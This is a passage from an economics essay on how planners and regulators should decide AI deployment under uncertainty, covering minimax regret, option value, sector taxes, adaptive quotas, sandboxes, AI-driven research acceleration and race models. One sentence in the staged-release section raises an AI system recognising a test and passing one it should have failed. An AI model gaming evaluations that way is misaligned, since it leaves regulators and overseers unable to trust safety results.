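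One reply is to use data to narrow the cases a planner considers. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) studies planners who build a confidence set, a range constructed to contain the truth with, say, 95% probability, and then minimise the worst loss within it. That worst-case loss serves as a guarantee, because the actual loss exceeds it at most 5% of the time. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and a safe fallback has a loss of 0.2. Someone who takes the recommended action only when its guaranteed loss is no more than 0.2, and otherwise uses the fallback, faces an expected loss of at most 0.24. Andrews and Chen also prove that this method can match or beat any other way of producing such guarantees.

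This could work for ordinary breaches, where firms have records. But when losses have a heavy tail, capping them at 1 assumes away much of the problem. Andrews and Chen have a separate method for unbounded losses, but it also needs data. For extinction, nobody can build a confidence set, so the choice of cases again depends on judgement.

A related weakness of minimax regret is that the planner's decision can depend on options they would never choose. Suppose a treaty forbids running the AI for more than 20 years. The planner in the two-hazard example wanted only 11.7 years, so the treaty should make no difference. But it lowers the best payoff available at a 1% hazard from 6.70 to 6.55, which reduces the regret from stopping early, and the planner now chooses 9.1 years. The treaty would not change the decision of a planner who used averaging or maximin.

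Another objection is that someone averse to ambiguity can be better off refusing free information. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system has a 3% chance of causing extinction, so a society with a cutoff of 4.9% will adopt it. The society is then offered a free safety test whose accuracy is known only to be between 30% and 90%. If the system passes, the risk could be as high as 6.7%, since the test might be misleading. If it fails, the risk could be as high as 22%. Both figures exceed the cutoff, so a maximin society that reconsiders after seeing the result will refuse the system either way. It would have adopted the system without the test, so by its own standard it should turn the test down.

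Defenders of maximin can answer that the society should decide beforehand what to do after each result. Ignoring the test is one such plan, so free information can't make the society worse off. But a government would have to stand by its plan after the system had failed, and few would. Robust control is another option. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) proves that the preferences it models satisfy the sure-thing principle, which holds that whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. A planner who follows that principle and updates on the result accordingly has no reason to avoid the test.

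A planner may also lack the authority to be cautious on other people's behalf. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that if a citizen is willing to accept an ambiguous prospect, a planner has no good reason to impose caution and deprive her of the expected benefit. This argument is persuasive for a new medicine that she can take or refuse, but much weaker for extinction, because one person's willingness to gamble exposes everybody else to the risk.

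### Combining experts who disagree

A planner who worries that all the experts might be wrong may be unable to blend their conflicting views consistently, though blending is the most natural response to disagreement. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with the example of disagreement over AI. Its planner adds up everyone's utilities, as a utilitarian would, but fears that the experts' models are distorted. The planner's formula includes maximin and Hansen and Sargent's rule as special cases. Mudekereza proves that under these conditions the planner always adopts one person's belief rather than a blend. In the two-hazard example, the planner would act on either 1% or 2%, and so run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

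This happens because some policies call for more caution than others, so the weights in a blended belief would have to change with the policy under consideration. A robust planner wants to avoid beliefs that are sensitive to what each policy might lead to. The planner also regards the blend as a statistical artefact with less support than the models it combines.

Blending is possible again when people have different tastes and at least some of them share a belief, but this helps only if each person holds a range of beliefs. If one expert considers hazards from 0.5% to 1.5% plausible and another considers 1% to 3% plausible, the planner can choose a value from the overlap, between 1% and 1.5%. Forecasting surveys usually collect a single number from each person, which hides any such overlap, so asking for ranges would be an easy improvement.

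Mudekereza's planner gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, out of respect for their confidence in their own models. This rule is doubtful for AI because a narrow range may reflect either knowledge or stubbornness, and the tournament gave little evidence about whose long-term estimates deserve trust.

### Testing policies against many models

Robust decision making lets analysts compare policies without first choosing the right model. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it around 2000. Mogensen and Thorstad explain in *Tough enough?* that its main innovation was to use computer models to extend older methods of scenario planning. Analysts run candidate policies through many possible futures, look for the conditions under which each one fails, and revise the policies accordingly. They often look for a policy that does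 well enough across the futures instead of one that is best in any one of them, an aim known as robust satisficing.

Suppose the log-utility planner wants a payoff of at least 6.2 if the hazard is 1% and at least 5.7 if it is 2%. Any period of use between about 5.5 and 10.9 years meets both requirements. The method doesn't determine which period to pick, but it does identify the hazard at which a chosen period would fail. With seven years of use, the payoff drops below 5.7 once the hazard passes 2.3% a year. Research should then aim to establish whether the hazard is above or below 2.3%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The method's weak point is that someone has to set the requirements, for example by deciding that 5.7 is good enough.

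Climate economists have carried out this kind of exercise on a much larger scale. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models from published components, with different assumptions about growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model and tested it in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, with every model weighted equally, did so nearly 30 years later.

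Minimax regret made climate policy stricter than averaging did, but in the two-hazard example it made AI policy looser. The rule moves policy away from whichever mistake could cause the most regret. Rennels and colleagues found that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused up to 15 times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. Most of that came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. If the AI planner averages, the possible regret from missing out on growth (0.44) is larger than the possible regret from running a dangerous system (0.19), so minimax regret leads to more use.

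That comparison depends on which cases are listed. If the worse hazard were 5% instead of 2%, a planner who averages over the two cases at even odds would refuse AI, while minimax regret would still allow three years of use. Minimax regret always allows some use if any case on the list favours AI, because a short enough trial causes almost no regret even in the worst case. A regulator who expects minimax regret to be precautionary, as it was for the climate, could be badly surprised.

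The climate result is also more robust than anything available for AI. When Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead of maximum regret, the recommended path was almost the same until 2050. They could draw on decades of published models. A similar study of AI would have only a handful, and their results differ even on whether faster growth makes extinction more likely.

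## Learning about harm, and regulating before it is known

A government that can't justify any particular estimate of the probability of harm today may have better evidence in a few years. If AI is hard to remove once people depend on it, the chance of learning more is a reason to delay deployment, even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural land. A developer can build next year instead of this year, but can't restore the land after building on it. Waiting keeps the choice open, so the developer can still act on whatever they learn in the meantime. Economists call this benefit "option value".

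Suppose a country is considering an AI tutor for all its schools. The tutor would bring benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it also damages students' learning, a harm of 40 a year. The decision covers two years, and researchers will know by the end of the first year if the tutor is harmful, whether or not schools use it.

| Choice | Expected value, year 1 | Expected value, year 2 | Total |
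|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then adopt if the tutor is safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Adopt now, and drop the tutor if it is harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The tutor would pass a simple cost-benefit test, because its expected value is positive in both years. But if the schools can't drop the tutor once they adopt it, waiting is worth twice as much as adopting it in the first year. The research is worth nothing to a country that has already committed, but it is worth 6 to a country that has waited, which without the research would adopt in the second year and expect only 2.

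If the schools could easily drop the tutor, the country should adopt it now. Most real cases fall between this and being stuck with it. With these numbers, waiting is better if the chance of getting stuck is above one third. If the schools would certainly be stuck, waiting is better only if the chance that the research detects the harm is above one third. A pause without the research just delays the benefits.

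### A disaster that may or may not be possible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or AI. Output grows faster with AI. At the start, nobody knows whether AI can cause a disaster, in which it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If it can, the disaster has the same chance of striking each year until it does. From then on, each sector that uses AI does yearly damage of D times its AI output. D is at least 1, so the planner would want every sector using AI to go back to the old technology, but each has some chance of being unable to.

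Let p be the current probability that a disaster is possible, and h the chance that it happens in a given year if it is possible. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), shrink at rate h. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, p starts at 20% and h is 5% a year. After 20 such years p has fallen to 8.4%, and after 40 it is 3.3%.

Now consider one sector deciding whether to use AI this year. Let R be what it would produce with the old technology, as a share of what it would produce with AI. Let s be the chance of being stuck, r the discount rate, and g and G the growth rates of the old technology and AI. If AI is equally well suited to every sector, the planner should let this one use it when

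1 − R > p × h × s × [R/(r − g) + (D − 1)/(r − G)]

The left side is the extra output from using AI this year. On the right, p × h × s is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector gets stuck with AI. The brackets hold the resulting losses. The sector would forgo the output it could have had by going back to the old technology, and it would do more damage than its AI output is worth, year after year.

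Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in D. A sector where misuse would do little damage passes the test while p is still fairly high, but a more dangerous one passes only after more years without harm. Adoption also speeds up over time. Once AI is well ahead of the old technology, halving p roughly doubles the net damage, D − 1, that the planner can accept.

Acemoglu and Lensman distribute D uniformly between 1 and 5. They set the chance of being stuck at 50%, the discount rate at 4% and growth with the old technology at 2%. The next table applies their formula to these values.

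| Quiet years so far | Chance that a disaster is possible | Sectors using AI, 2.6% growth | Sectors using AI, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

The faster-growing AI reaches its first sectors after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But it takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower-growing AI.

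In a sector with a D of 3 after 30 quiet years and 2.6% growth, using AI for the next year would add 16% of the sector's AI output, at an expected cost of 24%. With 3.8% growth, it would add 42%, at an expected cost of 136%. The expected cost rises proportionally more than the gain because damage grows along with AI output, and at 3.8% growth a 4% discount rate barely shrinks the damage that a stuck sector would do in the distant future.

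This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years with faster growth and 36 with slower growth, so the order reverses. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth must eventually lower the level of damage the planner can accept. But at a 5% discount rate, that would not happen in this example until about year 80, long after every sector had adopted AI. A government shouldn't slow down a promising technology because of a result that reverses when the discount rate changes by one percentage point.

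The result also depends on damage growing with AI's productivity. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) hold damage fixed in the *Online Appendix* to the published version, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The abstract of the published *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) accordingly restricts the claim to damages that are "large and proportional" to AI's productivity. Choi's deployment paradox similarly assumes that a breach does more damage as AI gets more capable. The assumption is plausible for cyberattacks, but a better AI tutor wouldn't obviously do more harm to students who had stopped thinking for themselves.

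### Quiet years and delayed harm

The model also assumes that everyone notices a disaster as soon as it strikes. If the harm instead takes 15 years to show, the first 15 quiet years provide no evidence, and after 30 years the chance that a disaster is possible is still 10.6%, not 5.3%. Putting the higher figure into the formula cuts adoption at year 30 from 29% of sectors to 7%. Even 7% is too high, because a disaster could already be under way without anyone having noticed.

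A planner could make a similar mistake if only very capable AI were dangerous. Decades without a disaster from weaker systems would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe, but p would keep falling anyway. So a government that relies on the absence of disasters should first ask how soon the harm would have appeared, and whether the systems so far could have caused it. If the harm would be slow to appear, or only more capable systems could cause it, gradual adoption loses much of its purpose.

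### Why one tax is not enough

Firms adopt AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it differs by sector. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = p × h × s × (D − the firm's own share of D)/(r − G) × AI output

Suppose D is 5 for social media platforms, because AI-made disinformation would badly damage democracy, but the platforms would bear only 1 of that. In hospitals D is 1.5, and the hospitals would bear 1.4 of it because patients can sue. With 2.6% growth, the platforms would start using AI in year 18, although they should wait until year 43. The hospitals would start in year 23, about a year too soon. In year 20, the right tax is 60% of AI output for the platforms and 1.5% for the hospitals.

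No uniform tax can make both the platforms and the hospitals adopt at the right time, because the firms that bear the least damage will always adopt first. A tax heavy enough to delay the platforms' adoption until year 43 would delay the hospitals' even longer, and patients would lose about two decades of benefits.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest another policy for such cases, a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with low social damage use AI freely and makes the rest wait until a set date. In the example, the regulator would bar the platforms until year 43. The regulator needs to know which sectors are dangerous and roughly how long to hold them back, but not how much damage each firm would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always beats leaving firms alone, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax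 generally works better than using either alone.

### When only use reveals harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about harm arrives over time, regardless of how much people use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which only real use can reveal harm. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

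The AI tutor shows how much this matters. The next table gives the best choice in each case, with its expected value in brackets.

| | Research reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Schools can drop the tutor | Adopt everywhere now (10) | Adopt everywhere now (10) |
| Schools can't drop the tutor | Wait (8) | Adopt in two-thirds of schools (4.7) |

If harm can be discovered only through use, a country that waits learns nothing and can expect just 2 from adopting in the second year, so waiting is worse than adopting everywhere at once. Partial adoption is best because each extra school that adopts makes the country more likely to discover the harm, but that school can't go back.

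Learning by doing can even justify using AI that looks like a bad bet. If the chance of harm were 28%, the tutor would have a negative expected value, and a country that could learn nothing should reject it. If use reveals harm, the country should adopt it in 43% of schools, even though those schools can't go back. The range in which this works is narrow, since at 30% the country should refuse again. (Two of the solutions in Gans's draft don't follow from its payoff functions, so these figures come from the payoff functions themselves.)

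Gans thinks learning in the lab suits products such as drugs and machines, which behave much the same in a trial as in the world. It works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behaviour only after millions of people use it. If most harms from AI are like that, regulators would learn little from a general pause.

But Gans has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. In his model, the planner suffers the damage for one period and can then stop adding to it. If the possible harm is extinction, nobody would be left to use what they learned, so learning by doing is no reason to adopt such a system sooner.

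A later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), compares bans and taxes with liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens. Liability often does better because firms then weigh the possible harm themselves, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate it beforehand. This is a good argument for harms that firms can afford to pay for, but a much weaker one for losses that exceed a firm's assets.

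### Why uncertainty favours pilots

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three options for a firm that is unsure about AI: deploying now, running a pilot, and waiting. In the model, AI's value to the firm is the firm's skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's capability. Deploying costs 2, and a firm that deploys now captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs 0.12 and builds skill, and the firm can then deploy or walk away.

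The next table uses Tewari's baseline values. AI's capability is 1 today, and its expected value next year is 1.8. In the uncertain case, next year's capability is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6.

| Choice | Value if capability will be 1.8 | Value if it will be 1 or 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, capturing 20% of improvements | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Deploy now, capturing 80% of improvements | 0.36 | 0.36 |
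| Run a pilot | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Wait | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Wider uncertainty makes the pilot the best choice, even though average progress is the same. After a pilot, the firm deploys if AI improves a lot and otherwise loses only the 0.12. Waiting also becomes more valuable for the same reason, but by less because the firm hasn't built any skill. A firm that has already deployed is exposed to both good and bad outcomes, so only the average matters to it.

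Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, describes the numbers as illustrations. They support pilots only if the skill gained still applies after a change of model. A demonstration built around one vendor's product might teach a company nothing it could use a year later.

In Tewari's model, the uncertainty is also about how good AI will become, not how much harm it will do. A firm can learn to use AI well from a pilot without learning that it is dangerous. If a tool seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of producing a single case. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that a wide release would be safe.

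### A regulator who doesn't know how firms learn

In the models discussed so far, the planner knows how evidence arrives. In practice, a developer usually learns about its technology before the regulator does, and the regulator may not know what the developer is learning or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for rules that work well however the developer learns. They use a maximin criterion, scoring each rule by its result under the worst possible learning process.

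In one model, a firm develops a technology that is either safe or harmful. The firm can stop at any level of development, which could stand for the computing power used in training or the number of users, but it can't undo what it has done. At any given degree of confidence that the technology is safe, the firm wants to go further than the regulator does, perhaps because it ignores harm to others.

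Suppose development can go up to level 10 and there is an 80% chance that the technology is safe. If it is safe, each unit of development is worth 1 to the firm and to society. If it is harmful, each further unit at level x costs the firm x and society x + x². The firm will continue as long as it puts the odds of safety at x to 1 or better. With no new information, those odds stay at 4 to 1, so it stops at level 4. The regulator would like it to stop at about 1.5.

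A regulator could get an uninformed firm to stop there with either a tax of 0.5 per unit of development or a quota that forbids going past 1.5. The table shows the expected value to society, leaving out tax revenue.

| Rule | Firm learns nothing | Firm learns the truth at once | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.7 | 8.0 | −36.3 |
| Tax of 0.5 per unit | 0.75 | 8.0 | −13.5 |
| Quota at 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

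In the worst case without any rule, the firm learns nothing before level 4. It arrives there still 80% confident that the technology is safe, and would stop if it expected no news. Beyond that level, a harmful technology produces bad news just often enough that each stretch without any makes the firm barely willing to continue. If none arrives, the firm's confidence rises to 83% at level 5 and 91% at level 10. With more frequent bad news, the firm would discover the harm sooner, and with less frequent news, it would be too worried to continue.

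A harmful technology then has a 40% chance of reaching level 10 undetected. A regulator with the same 91% confidence would have wanted to stop at level 2.7. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, because the firm's growing confidence justifies continuing by the firm's standards but not by society's. Society would have been better off if the firm had learned nothing and stopped at level 4.

The tax reduces the problem but does not solve it. A taxed firm needs more reassurance to keep going, so bad news has to arrive more often, and the chance that a harmful technology reaches level 10 falls to 19%. Society still loses heavily because the damage at high levels is so great. If the highest possible level were 20 instead of 10, the worst case under the tax would be −67, while the quota would still guarantee 0.75. A tax that rose steeply enough with the level of development would also work,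 but it would act as a quota in practice.

The quota gives this guarantee because, below the limit, the firm pays no tax on further development and wants more development than the regulator does. So if bad news makes the firm stop early, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. At the limit, the firm has to stop however optimistic it has become. Koh and Sanguanmoo's version also charges a fixed entry fee, which matters only if the regulator values the revenue.

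### Is the worst case realistic?

Weak optimism arises naturally when harm comes as rare, severe events, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, because each month without one makes the developer a little more confident. A November 2025 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* applies this to the argument of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the best way to make AI safe is by "iteratively and gradually releasing it" and learning from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the possibility of learning is not reassuring by itself, since a little learning can lead to a worse outcome than none.

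Their reply shows that gradual release can fail, but not that it usually does. If the firm in the example learned the truth immediately, society would get 8.0 without any rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think worst-case reasoning is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it here because the worst case is plausible and very bad.

### What a quota costs if the technology is safe

If the technology is safe, a quota at level 1.5 gives up 85% of the benefits available at level 10. The choice between the tax and the quota therefore depends on how much the regulator trusts the firm to discover the truth early. If the firm either learns everything at once or learns in the worst way, the tax is better on average when the chance that it learns everything at once is above about 68%.

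To address this drawback, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a quota that adjusts to the regulator's own evidence. In their example, the regulator should raise the limit to about 2.5 at 90% confidence in safety, 3.9 at 95%, and 9.5 at 99%. These figures ignore anything the regulator expects to learn later, which could justify a somewhat higher limit. The firm's optimism shouldn't affect the limit, because the regulator can't tell whether it rests on strong evidence.

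The loss caused by the quota therefore depends on the regulator's expertise. A regulator that learns nothing would keep a safe technology at 1.5 forever, so funding independent testing could help more than fine-tuning the limit. Delayed harm is again a problem, because a regulator that counted every year without visible harm as evidence of safety would raise the limit too soon.

The 2025 version adds that a regulator would have no reason to abandon the moving quota midway. If a firm stops below the limit, the regulator can infer that the firm should have stopped already, so pausing can't win it looser rules. Any quota also needs a level that the regulator can measure. A limit on training computation would loosen by itself as better algorithms got more capability out of the same computing power.

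### Sandboxes and staged release

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their quota resembles the regulatory sandboxes many governments already run. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) reports that Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016 and that more than 70 jurisdictions had one by the early 2020s. The EU's AI Act required every member state to set up at least one for AI by 2 August 2026. A developer can test its system there under supervision before selling it, but remains liable for any harm. At the end, the developer gets a report it can use as evidence in audits.

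Small-scale supervised testing resembles development under a limit, and it gives the regulator its own evidence. But the EU's sandboxes are voluntary. A developer that stays out can release its system as widely as it likes, as long as it meets the Act's other requirements. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the limit protects society because it binds the firms that want to exceed it, so their theorem supports a compulsory limit much more than it supports the existing sandboxes.

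*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds that, a decade after the first sandbox, there is still little evidence that sandboxes are good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes help the firms that take part, but don't show whether the resulting products benefit anyone else or how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly.

Staged release, in which a developer offers a system first to a few thousand people and then to millions, can come closer to the moving quota. Each stage has a limit, and use at one stage can reveal harms that laboratory tests would not find. But the limit works as a quota only if someone other than the developer has to approve the next stage. A developer that expands whenever nothing has gone wrong could be following Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case step by step. Whoever approves the next stage also needs better evidence than a lack of reported harm,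 such as results from their own tests, although an AI system that recognises a test might pass one it should have failed.

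## Capability that depends on deployment

Staged release limits how many people use an AI system, but those people also pay its developer, who can spend the money on building a more capable one. The models leave this out. Choi takes capability (θ) as given and plans for a single period. Jones sets growth with AI at 10% a year and, in his first model, treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once. Growiec and Prettner tie growth after an AI takeover to the historical pace of improvement in computing power, 20–30% a year. They mention that using AI in research creates feedback loops, but keep the historical rate because anything faster is speculative. Acemoglu and Lensman also give AI a fixed growth rate. So none of these models can show how a limit on use would affect later AI.

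### Money from customers

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026. He notes that more revenue means more money for computing power. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* calls the 2026 acceleration "simply astonishing" but says it may be a temporary jump that came when coding agents got good enough to be widely useful.

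These figures don't show how much capability an extra dollar of sales buys. Some evidence also suggests that money didn't cause the latest acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster.

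### AI that works on AI research

The more likely explanation is that AI now does some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

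Both numbers are uncertain. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

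Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods, so if compute doesn't speed up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only researchers speed up, methods improve with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Her estimate is higher, at ten, because good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

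A 26% share of the work can't produce that by itself. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude would also have to make people much faster at the work they still lead. That is possible, but the 26% figure doesn't measure it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own research, with AI automating some components while humans remained involved. But The News International reported in November 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI-led research has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but it is much less clear by how much, or whether the same is true elsewhere.

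All of this research happens inside the labs. When a hospital decides how much access to give an agent, it affects that research only through what it pays.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Most people who forecast AI progress in recent years underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, in about 2054.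 By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These misses show that a value of θ chosen in 2024 would be badly out of date by now. They don't prove that AI is speeding itself up. Todd attributes his own partly to doubts about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and anyone who assumed a constant rate that was too low would have made the same mistake.

Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Capability has therefore run far ahead of the output growth that Jones's models count as the benefit of AI. If the danger from AI rises with capability, it could be growing faster than the benefit.

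### When danger speeds up along with growth

Jones notes that AI seems most likely to be an existential threat in the same worlds where it raises living standards most. But his first model uses separate numbers for growth (g) and the catastrophe hazard (δ), and only their ratio determines how rich society should get before it stops. If feedback multiplies both g and δ by k, the ratio doesn't change, so society still aims for the same consumption and accepts the same total risk, but gets there in 1/k of the time.

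The answer changes if danger speeds up more than growth does. Let the hazard rise as k to the power 1.5. With Jones's values of 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the ratio becomes

g/δ = 10/√k

Society should use AI only while this ratio is higher than the value of a year of life, which starts at 6 years of consumption. The ratio falls to 6 when k reaches 2.78, and at higher values of k society shouldn't use AI at all. The table shows the best policy for a planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1).

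| Speed-up (k) | Years of use, hazard rises with k | Total risk | Years of use, hazard rises with k^1.5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 40 | 33% |
| 1.4 | 29 | 33% | 18 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 33% | 5.4 | 14% |
| 2.78 | 14 | 33% | 0 | 0% |

METR's range for Anthropic, 1.1 to 2.9, would cover almost every row of this table, but METR measures progress on benchmarks, whereas k also multiplies economic growth.

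In the table, the speed-up is present from the start. Suppose instead that use causes it, and that each year of use doubles the pace. If the hazard rises in proportion to growth, the full 55-fold rise in consumption and the full 33% risk occur within just under five years. If the hazard rises with k^1.5, society should stop after about 16 months, with consumption up 26% and a total risk of 3%. Under that same assumption, a planner who had fixed g and δ at their starting values would intend to continue for 40 years, but the hazard would reach about 23% a year by the end of the third year.

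The exponent of 1.5 is invented, and the right number could be below 1. AI might speed up safety research as much as anything else, in which case faster progress would make each step safer. But the number may be above 1 because some safeguards take a fixed amount of time, such as passing a law or watching for harms that take years to appear.

### Why a single firm ignores the feedback

In Choi's model, the feedback from deployment to capability can raise or lower deployment. Suppose loss severity (λ) and readiness (μ) are both 2, next year's capability is this year's plus 0.2 times this year's deployment, and the firm weighs both years' profits equally.

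| Capability this year (θ) | Best deployment, ignoring feedback | Best deployment, counting feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.43 |

When θ is 1, the firm is in the range where the deployment paradox applies. A better system would raise its security burden by more than its productivity, so the firm deploys slightly less to hold capability back. When θ is 4, a better system would raise the firm's profit, so it deploys slightly more. Leaving out the feedback therefore makes the model slightly overstate deployment in the first case and slightly understate it in the second.

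The cut in the first row also depends on the firm having to use next year's system, perhaps because the vendor withdraws the old one. If the firm could keep the old system, it would have no reason to deploy less.

Even if a firm were the vendor's only customer, this foresight would raise its profit over the two years by only about 0.2%. One of 1,000 equal customers would change its deployment by less than 0.0001, because the other 999 almost entirely determine how capable the next system is. So an executive can safely ignore the feedback.

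A regulator can't ignore the feedback, because it also affects people outside the firm. Suppose a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, and θ is 4. If the firm ignores the feedback, the better system raises its profit by 0.11 the next year but raises outsiders' expected losses by 0.36. Criminals may get the better AI too, which would make things worse.

### Racing against rivals

Developers have much more influence on capability than their customers do, but they also have rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how safe to make its system, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk of disaster). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins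 safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader makes its system 40% safe, its rival can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 20%, which is also worth 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would overtake. The leader therefore stops at 40%. In general, as long as its lead is smaller than e, it chooses

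safety = lead/enmity

and if the lead is larger than e, it can afford to be completely safe. The next table gives the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
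| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model's risk levels are high because it assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, so its comparisons between scenarios are more informative. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. So does knowing how close the rivals are, because a team with a narrow lead then knows it could lose by being careful.

Safety research doesn't always help in a race like this, because developers can use the gains to go faster, a problem that Robert Trager and colleagues studied in later models. In the two-team example, suppose a breakthrough makes every system 10 percentage points safer without slowing development. The leader then has to cut its own precautions by 10 points and go faster, because otherwise its rival would overtake it. The risk stays at 60%, and only a breakthrough of more than 20 points would reduce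 it. But if research halved how much each precaution slows a team down, the leader would make its system 80% safe instead of 40%. In a race, then, it's more useful to reduce how much precautions slow developers down than to make systems safer by default.

Feedback from AI to research could also make a lead grow by itself. Growiec and Prettner expect extra computing power and self-improvement to compound the differences between AI systems until one may dominate the others. In the race model, a leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. But if an early lead decides the outcome, teams have more reason to neglect safety to get one, and the model doesn't include that stage of the race.

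### When faster growth makes people safer

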